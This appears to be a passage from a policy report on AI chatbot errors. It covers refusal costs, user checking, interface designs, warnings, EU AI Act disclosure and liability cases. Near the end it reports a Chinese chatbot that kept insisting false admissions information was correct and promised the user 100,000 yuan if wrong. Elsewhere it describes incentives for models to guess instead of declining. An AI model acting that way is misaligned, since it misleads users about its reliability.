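Refusing to answer can cause harm. Someone who can't get an answer about an acronym will probably look it up, but someone who can't get one about worrying symptoms may do nothing. Amer and colleagues warn that withholding permitted information can keep people from recognizing a danger. A provider that counts only the errors its filter blocks will miss this harm.

Extra checks also take time and money. The double-answer check uses three model calls per question instead of one. At one cent per call, that would add $2 per 100 questions. GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers per 100 questions on that difficult test, so each avoided error would cost about 7 cents. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the check removed the same proportion of them, each avoided error would cost about $3. That is still far cheaper than having users spend more than three hours checking per error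 found.

Better accuracy may also make users less vigilant, which can cancel part of the benefit. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider how the Act's requirements, including human oversight, interact. To do this properly, a provider would have to count the errors that still get past users after an improvement, because the model's error rate would not show a loss of vigilance.

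### Why a provider may prefer a system that always answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy rankings discourage providers from adopting methods already known to reduce hallucinations. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49% of the questions correctly. If OpenAI alone had adopted the double-answer check, GPT-5 would have fallen seven points behind Grok 4 while giving less than a third as many wrong answers.

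Customers may also push providers towards building models that guess, because people notice every refusal but miss many errors. Suppose a model is only 50% sure of an answer, and users catch 20% of wrong answers, roughly the same share as participants caught in Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment. If the model guesses, its answer will seem right 50% + 50% × 80% = 90% of the time. Even if it is only 10% sure, its guess will seem right 82% of the time. A provider that relied on user ratings could therefore conclude that guessing works well. A wrong guess also usually harms the user or a third party rather than the provider, whereas refusals may annoy users enough that they switch to a competitor.

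Providers don't always give in to these pressures. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than the older o4-mini. Business customers may also want a system that declines to answer, if they know how much harm an error does them. If a wrong answer does a hospital nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 61 − 9 × 9 = −20 per 100 questions on the factual test, even with the double-answer check, so the hospital would have done better not to use it for questions that difficult.

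## Design that helps users notice errors

Some errors will always reach users, so the interface needs to help users notice them. To catch an error, a user has to doubt the answer, check it, find the mistake and act on it, and most interface features target one of these steps. Designers can raise doubt by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but" or by coloring uncertain words. They can make checking quicker with links and quoted passages, or add an explanation in the hope that users will spot a flaw in it. They can also make users answer the question themselves or wait before seeing the AI's answer, so that users can form their own view to compare it with.

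A feature that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones, so an experiment needs to measure both.

### Source links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers had no supporting material, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

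| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When answers came with links alone, people caught 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and rejected about 6 fewer of every 100 right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. When an answer came with both links and an explanation, people caught hardly any more errors than when it came with neither.

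Theta was wrong half the time, which makes explanations look worse than they might be in practice. If the percentages in the table applied to 1,000 answers of which only 50 were wrong, adding explanations would lead users to accept about 2 more wrong answers and reject about 105 fewer right ones. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer is about 45 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people are unlikely to reject a third of the right answers from such a reliable system.

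Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a link beside a wrong AI answer, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Since the linked pages were mostly accurate, many people who opened them must have missed the evidence or failed to act on it.

Some of the benefit came from the mere presence of links. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. This may be why links led people to accept more right answers, although a link is a poor reason to trust an answer if nobody opens it.

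### Cheaper checks and apparent completeness

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links and explanations differ because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a good source lowers k, the effort of a check. An explanation may leave k unchanged but lower the user's guess of e, the error rate.

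Other results from the Theta experiment fit this account. Participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when a wrong answer appeared alone, but only 27.6% of the time when it came with an explanation. They also rated how well each answer was justified on a seven-point scale. Explained answers averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong, so the ratings gave almost no indication of whether an explained answer was correct.

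Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help more directly. They asked 162 people to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
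|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model-written explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81% to 86%. A company that measured only accuracy and speed could therefore conclude that explanations were the best choice, and miss that people who saw them caught only about half as many errors as people who saw the paragraphs.

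These catch rates are far higher than the about 20% in Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, mainly because Irons and colleagues told people to look for errors. They also excluded most responses from people who had not opened the evidence. Their experiment therefore measures how well people find errors once they check, and provides little evidence of how many people would check in the first place.

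The study was also a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every fact, including the false ones, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. Participants believed a second AI was checking the first, but it was usually defending the first AI's claims. A model instructed to look for faults, or to give the case for and against, might do better.

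An explanation can make an answer easier to check if it contains evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the numbers could see that Brazil has about half. Kim and colleagues found that people still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference could partly reflect those particular questions.

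### When a short passage is not enough

Evidence that takes less effort to check helps only if it is enough to judge the answer. Irons and colleagues analysed simple facts, such as where a study took place, separately from lists and summaries. The type of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy on the simple facts. For lists and summaries, people given the full article did better than those given explanations. They also seemed to do better than those given three paragraphs, though this difference could have been due to chance.

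People with only the paragraphs were also more likely to reject lists and summaries than people with the full article. They may have rejected them as a precaution because they couldn't confirm the whole answer. A paragraph can show that a drug has a certain side effect, for example, without showing that a list of side effects is complete. This is a serious limitation because omissions are already among the hardest errors to notice.

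Showing users evidence can give them a false sense of completeness. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions from a database linking foods, chemicals and diseases. In an early version, tables beside the chat showed what the software had looked up. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the software looked up gout but not spinach, and the only sign was a missing row. Some of the five students who tried this version trusted the evidence too much because it looked orderly.

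The researchers then built a version that shows the evidence before the answer, and watched six people with food-science experience use it. Some traced errors back to the database or noticed that it was incomplete. But nobody could verify information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. The study is too small to show how often the design works, but the problem of missing information applies to any tool that shows users only what it found.

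### Admitting uncertainty

Systems can also tell users when an answer is doubtful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could use any other source. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

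When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, the share of questions people answered correctly rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. When it expressed doubt impersonally, the share was 67.9%, an increase that could have been due to chance. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, but they had an unfair advantage because the AI was right only half the time.

Within each group, the researchers also compared answers with and without the phrase:

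| Wording | Correct when the AI was wrong, without and with the phrase | Correct when the AI was right, without and with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 43.6%, 52.0% | 92.2%, 89.2% |
| Impersonal | 32.8%, 48.0% | 94.8%, 83.1% |

The first-person phrase helped people catch about 8 more of every 100 wrong answers, but it also led them to reject 3 more of every 100 right ones. Both effects were larger with the impersonal phrase. These breakdowns are exploratory, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

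The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so "I'm not sure" was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. Phrases that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more. There was no sign that warnings on some answers led users to assume the others were safe. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw any expression of doubt got 33.0% right, about the same as the impersonal group and less than the first-person group got on answers without the phrase.

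Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The rate for the neutral "I would answer it's" was 68%. Providers therefore still signal confidence when they leave out words of doubt, because people treat a plain answer as a fairly confident one.

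### Highlighted words and withheld answers

Highlighting uncertain words could in principle show users where to look for errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this on 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice took one of four forms: plain, with uncertain words highlighted in color, with a reminder to verify the information, or rewritten to argue for an answer without stating it.

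The results below are for the logic questions, and cover only cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Bad advice rejected | Good advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% |
| Highlighted | 62% | 48% |
| Answer only implied | 63% | 42% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% |

Highlighting made people reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of bad advice and ignore 14 more of every 100 pieces of good advice. The increase in ignored good advice could have been due to chance, but if it was real, highlighting would do more harm than good when the AI is usually right. The reminder struck the best balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice, though it did not clearly help in the bean task, and general warnings have had weak effects elsewhere.

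One problem with highlighting may be that the colors marked words to which the model had given a low probability, which are not always the words most likely to be wrong. A model may give "large" a low probability only because "big" would fit equally well, and it may give a false date a high probability. Users who rely on the colors could then check the wrong words. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlights reduced overreliance when people searched for information, so a better measure of uncertainty, or a simpler task, might give better results.

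In the bean task, withholding the answer meant leaving out the last step of the calculation. This raised the share of bad advice that people resisted from 15% to 43%, but lowered the share of good advice they followed from 91% to 67%, if any move towards the advice counts as following it. Some people may have ignored the advice because they didn't want to do the arithmetic.

### Making people think before they see the answer

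Withholding an answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgment so that people have to think. Doctors used it long before chatbots, for example by pausing to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion.

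When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI.

Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with forcing (57%) as with the ordinary designs (56%). People did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, with accuracy falling from roughly 72% to 67%. One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure, but this made no clear difference.

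Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, accuracy at picking the ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was wider on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

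The effect of a prompt also depends on what it makes users think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse, so adding friction does not always make people more careful. Users still found the questions about changing a step more helpful than those about assumptions.

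### Why companies may avoid friction

Users often dislike the features that protect them. In the medical experiment, people who saw the AI express doubt in the first person caught more errors but were less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). Bo and colleagues' participants found the advice less helpful when it included any of the three additions. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A warm tone made people side with a chatbot more when it was wrong, but it may also benefit the chatbot company commercially.

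A company that relies on user ratings, which can already reward guessing, will therefore tend to prefer explanations to expressions of doubt. Blanchard and colleagues also think organizations are unlikely to highlight doubtful words or say when they have no data behind an answer. They expect a general warning to be the easiest feature for organizations to add.

Besides the commercial objection to friction, there is the time it takes users. Suppose a 30-second wait cuts the share of wrong suggestions people follow by 16 percentage points, the average for the forcing designs. If 25% of suggestions are wrong, users wait about 12 minutes for each extra error they avoid. If 1% are wrong, they wait more than five hours. A wait before every answer would be absurd for a good chatbot, but one before a drug dose or a bank transfer could be worthwhile.

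Companies have less reason to avoid features that make checking easier. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study found the three paragraphs as easy to use as the explanations, and easier than the full article. The paragraphs also saved them time compared with reading the article. Providers still have to find the right paragraphs, and users who check may discover how often the product is wrong.

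### Whether the effects last in real products

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions in which the AI was wrong 25% to 50% of the time. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people handle invented answers in real settings, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would last through months of ordinary use.

Links probably help users catch errors much less in real products than in the Theta experiment. Participants in the experiment opened a link about a quarter of the time, whereas the Pew Research Center found that people clicked a link in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits. If links worked only when people opened them, the ten-point gain in the catch rate would shrink to less than half a point at that lower rate. This is a good reason to show the relevant passage on the screen instead of putting it behind a link. In real products, the linked sources also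 often fail to support the answer.

Many chatbot answers have seemed to be backed by evidence but given users no way to check it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers in their logs referred to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The share with web addresses could be much higher for today's chatbots, because the conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and the saved copies may have lost some links that users could see.

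In the same logs, users were more likely to question or dispute answers that expressed doubt. This is only weak evidence that expressions of doubt affect users outside the laboratory, because chatbots may express doubt mostly on difficult questions, where users might have questioned the answers anyway.

The effects could also fade with repetition. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. Features that appear only on doubtful answers should stay effective longer than those that appear on every answer, provided the system can identify the doubtful ones. A provider could test whether a feature's effect fades by showing it to a random half of its users for several months and comparing how many known errors each half catches at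 the start and at the end.

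## Warnings, labels and other disclosure

The easiest way to make users more careful is to tell them that AI makes mistakes. ChatGPT's standard warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Companies also disclose other information about their AI, sometimes to people who never use it.

| Disclosure | Example | Who receives it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "AI can make mistakes" | User | Whether the user doubts an answer |
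| AI label | "You are chatting with an AI" | User or later reader | Whether people realize that their doubts about AI apply |
| Technical information | Tests of how often an AI scribe gets drug names wrong | Deployer | Whether to use the system, for which tasks and with what safeguards |
| Public reporting | Published error rates or a register of incidents | Regulators, buyers, insurers, researchers | How hard providers work to reduce errors |

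Warnings and labels mainly affect whether users doubt an AI's output, which is the first of the four steps in catching an error. They don't make the other three steps easier. Technical information and public reports can reduce harm even if users never see them.

### What general warnings achieve

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard warning on 186 medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

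This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so they measured how often students took advice, not how often they caught errors. The students also committed to an answer first and seldom gave it up, so a warning had little room to help. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with a warning halving the odds of a changed answer or more than doubling them.

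Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two larger experiments. In the first, with 603 US adults, most participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject. The article influenced people who saw the standard warning after reading it about as much as people who saw no warning. A statistical comparison favored "no effect" of the warning over "some effect" by almost six to one.

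Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article influenced them about as much as it did everyone else. The researchers suggest that these readers didn't know enough economics to spot the flaws in the arguments. If so, the passage wouldn't have helped, because it didn't show them how to find the errors.

The second experiment, with 620 people, added a short note after the article. The note said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence. Among people who also saw a passage on AI's limitations, the researchers could no longer detect any influence.

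Opinions about tax policy differ greatly from a wrong drug dose, and the participants had little reason to look anything up. The note also requires someone to know already which claims are false. A provider that knew this in advance would correct the answer instead, but one that discovered an error later could still notify the people who had received the answer, as carmakers do when they recall a car.

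### Why specific warnings do better

Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students then used it for both tasks. Those warned about source summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on the math problems, where students still did little checking.

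Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and others said the time limit had kept them from checking. The effect of even a specific warning therefore depends on whether users believe it and have time to follow it.

A general warning appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most, it corrects people who thought the AI never made mistakes. A specific warning shows users where checking is likely to be worth the effort.

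In the earlier example, checking is worthwhile for the user only when more than 5% of answers are wrong, and it finds 60% of errors. Suppose 40 of this user's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 30 of those errors are in the 100 answers that summarize sources.

| What the warning leads the user to believe | Answers checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of answers are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 30% of source summaries are wrong, and about 1% of other answers | 100 | 18 |
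| Any answer could be disastrously wrong | 1,000 | 24 |

Even a perfectly accurate general warning does not help in this example, because a 4% error rate is too low to justify checking. Frightening the user into checking everything catches only six more errors than the specific warning and requires 900 more checks.

Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for specific warnings promising but limited, and none of the studies they review compared more and less error-prone subjects within one experiment. General warnings sometimes help too; a reminder to verify helped Bo and colleagues' participants with logic questions. Specific warnings also go out of date as models improve, and a provider that keeps warning about a weakness it has fixed will teach users to ignore its warnings.

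Warnings also compete with advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same organization posts the disclaimer and markets the system, often as reliable or already vetted. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer. Removing such a claim could change users' expectations more than adding a disclaimer in small print.

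### What companies tell their users

Companies often put their bluntest warnings in the terms of use, which few people read before asking a question. In its October 2025 terms, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. According to Windows Central, a Microsoft spokesperson dismissed this as "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing. ConductAtlas, which tracks terms of service, recorded a revision effective September 30, 2026, so the terms may no longer include the entertainment wording. Its summary of the terms includes a ban on using outputs for consequential decisions about people's legal, financial or employment rights "without appropriate human oversight".

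OpenAI also makes its business customers "solely responsible" for how they use outputs and for evaluating their accuracy, including by human review where appropriate. A bank that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model is therefore responsible for checking the chatbot's answers. The bank may then post a warning asking its own customers to check them, though they know less than the bank or OpenAI about how the system fails.

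OpenAI has also revised ChatGPT's terms on professional advice, but says the model's behavior hasn't changed. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Oliver Roberts calls the revision "just a shift in liability" and doubts whether it will be enough. Such terms, if courts accept them, change who pays for errors without making errors less common.

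Warnings inside a product can also be hard to find. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that users saw a disclaimer on medical advice in Google's AI Overviews only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end (republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). There, in smaller and lighter type, Google advised them to consult a professional and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

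Google didn't dispute the placement, but replied that the summaries often recommend seeking medical attention. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer to be the first thing people see, in type as large as the rest. Moving the same wording to the top might do little, though, because Kıyak and colleagues displayed their warning prominently and it made no measurable difference. Google has also removed AI Overviews for some medical searches, which prevents errors there whether or not anyone reads a disclaimer.

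Chatbots have become much less likely to include medical disclaimers in their answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only when a model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

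Disclaimers were less common on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all years, they accompanied 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment.

The researchers report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from that year, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. They tested only four models from 2025, so a simple average would be about 10%.

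The fall in disclaimers probably did less harm than it appears to. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it is arguably more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells people what to do next. They also used the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any permanent warning an app displays around the chat. Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, although even an accurate model can mislead someone who mistakes its answer for a doctor's opinion.

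### AI labels and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains three main disclosure duties that relate to errors. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff | Since February 2, 2025, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
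| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers usable information about them | From December 2, 2027 for listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50 | Providers and deployers must disclose certain uses of AI | Since August 2, 2026, with a later deadline for marking the output of older systems |

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers with systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to add these marks.

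Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can leave such text unlabeled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception assumes that review is a good substitute for a label, even though reviewers can miss a large share of errors.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but not how often it is wrong. An airline passenger who knows they are talking to a chatbot still can't tell from that whether its answer about refunds is correct.

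A label may not even make people more careful. Some of Spearing and colleagues' participants read the trickle-down article under the name "Alex Kennedy" and others under the name "ChatGPT". The article influenced both groups, with no significant difference between them. Spearing and colleagues also cite research in which people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false. Such a label would help readers reject errors but also make them reject accurate information.

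Labeling guidance as AI-generated could lead some people to make more mistakes. In a 2026 study described by Scientific American, participants sorted images with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those told that the guidance came from AI, people who felt positive about AI did worse than people who didn't. There was no such gap among those told that it came from humans.

Labels are more useful when they let later readers trace where a text came from. A doctor who sees that AI drafted an old note can look for a recording or ask the patient again. The marks required by Article 50 could help medical software identify such notes automatically, if the marks remain when someone copies the text into another system.

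### Information for staff and deployers

Article 4 originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes the change as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Under the new article, companies don't have to bring anyone to a specific level of literacy. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it.

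A company might therefore comply by circulating a leaflet, but this may not reduce errors. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and the text didn't reduce this rate.

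Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician notes that the doctors in Pakistan, who scored lower when their AI advice contained planted errors, had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making providers disclose how often their AI is wrong. The instructions they give deployers must cover a high-risk system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the measures used to test it, and known circumstances that could create risks. If a hospital learned that a system often confuses similar drug names, it could turn off the affected feature or make doctors confirm each drug separately. Either would reduce harm without requiring doctors to distrust every line of the system's output.

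Many systems will be exempt from these duties even after they take effect. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Some providers publish technical information voluntarily. Microsoft (2026) has a "Transparency Note" for the personal version of Copilot, meant to explain how the technology works and the choices behind it. It has a separate document for organizations. Such documents are most useful when they report errors on tasks like the deployer's own. The deployer also has to give those results significant weight, which Ontario didn't do when it approved its AI scribes.

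### Reporting errors and incidents

A provider's tests of its AI can't show what happens after people act on the AI's answers. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that harm from AI health advice is largely invisible to public health institutions because no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting the harm, and independent researchers can't measure it. The paper recommends measures ranging from voluntary steps by platforms to regulation.

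Outsiders can track AI errors in legal cases because court decisions are public. Charlotin built his database without any company's cooperation, and he could count new cases each quarter and notice when their rapid growth leveled off. By contrast, if a chatbot gives someone bad advice about chest pain, the only evidence may be a private conversation and a hospital record that doesn't mention AI.

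The AI Act fills a small part of this gap. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, to national authorities. But a general chatbot that answers a health question usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act.

A register of incidents can show how much harm an error can do and alert other companies to a fault they share. American pilots already report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which publishes the lessons without names. But a register can't show how common errors are, because a popular product will attract more reports than an obscure one that fails more often. Measuring the error rate requires checking a random sample of answers, as OpenAI did with real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI published those results voluntarily, and a company with worse results could have withheld them.

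### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure to consumers routinely fail. For such a law to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly and, least likely of all, people must read it, understand it and use it well. A single disclosure can be longer than anyone wants to read, and even short ones accumulate until people ignore them all.

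Their usual examples are documents such as loan agreements and medical consent forms, but the argument applies well to AI. ChatGPT's seven-word warning is easy to take in, but it doesn't tell users which answers to check. A technical document can give much more detail, but hardly anyone will read it before asking a health question. Simplifying the document doesn't fully solve the problem, because error rates differ so much between subjects that a single number would mislead people.

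Ben-Shahar and Schneider's more serious objection is that disclosure can take the place of better regulation. Lawmakers can require a warning without spending much money or upsetting many companies, and then feel that they have dealt with the problem. So even if a warning costs almost nothing, a tiny benefit may not be enough to justify it.

Disclosure can help even if it never reaches consumers. Suppose a hospital group's doctors produce 40,000 AI-drafted notes a day, and its purchasing department learns that one AI scribe makes a serious error in 2% of notes and another in 1%. Choosing the second prevents 400 faulty notes a day, even if no doctor sees the figures. An insurer could also ask for the error rate before setting the hospital's premium. Hospitals and insurers have the experts, time and financial incentive to understand these figures.

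But they don't necessarily want what patients want. A hospital might choose the less accurate scribe because it is faster. Someone who uses a free chatbot at home also has no purchasing department, and usually no insurer that asks about the chatbot's accuracy, so a regulator would have to do the reading.

The EU has part of what this would require. Since July 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. Its remit includes AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company develops both, and AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. But it enforces the duties in the AI Act, which sets no minimum accuracy for ordinary chatbots. The Office could penalize a provider for failing to tell people they were talking to an AI, but not for giving too many wrong answers if the provider had met all its disclosure duties.

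## Who is liable under current law

A company that complies with the AI Act may still be liable for its AI's errors. Companies often argue in their defense that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that the user could have checked. Some courts have accepted versions of this argument and others have rejected it.

Under fault liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a warning can be evidence of care. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. A court can also order a company to stop repeating a falsehood, and in Germany it can do so even if the company wasn't careless.

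### A link to the right answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page with the actual rule, that Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

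In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

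The tribunal found that a customer had no reason to doubt information on the airline's own website. The decision can't rest on the effort of checking, which would have taken one click. The tribunal also rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Two cases in which warnings helped the provider

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the court ruled for OpenAI. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the output described the suit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The suit did not involve Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. But Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

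A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI for several independent reasons. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and ChatGPT's statements about its limits. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters admitted he had suffered no loss.

The ruling therefore only weakly supports the view that users are responsible for checking. Riehl checked, so nobody acted on the error. If an employer had believed a similar story despite the same on-screen warnings and fired someone, the court would have had to consider an actual loss and a reader who had taken the answer as fact.

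The Hangzhou Internet Court in China gave warnings a more formal role. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a user, Mr. Liang, asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot repeated that the information was correct. Its replies also said he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

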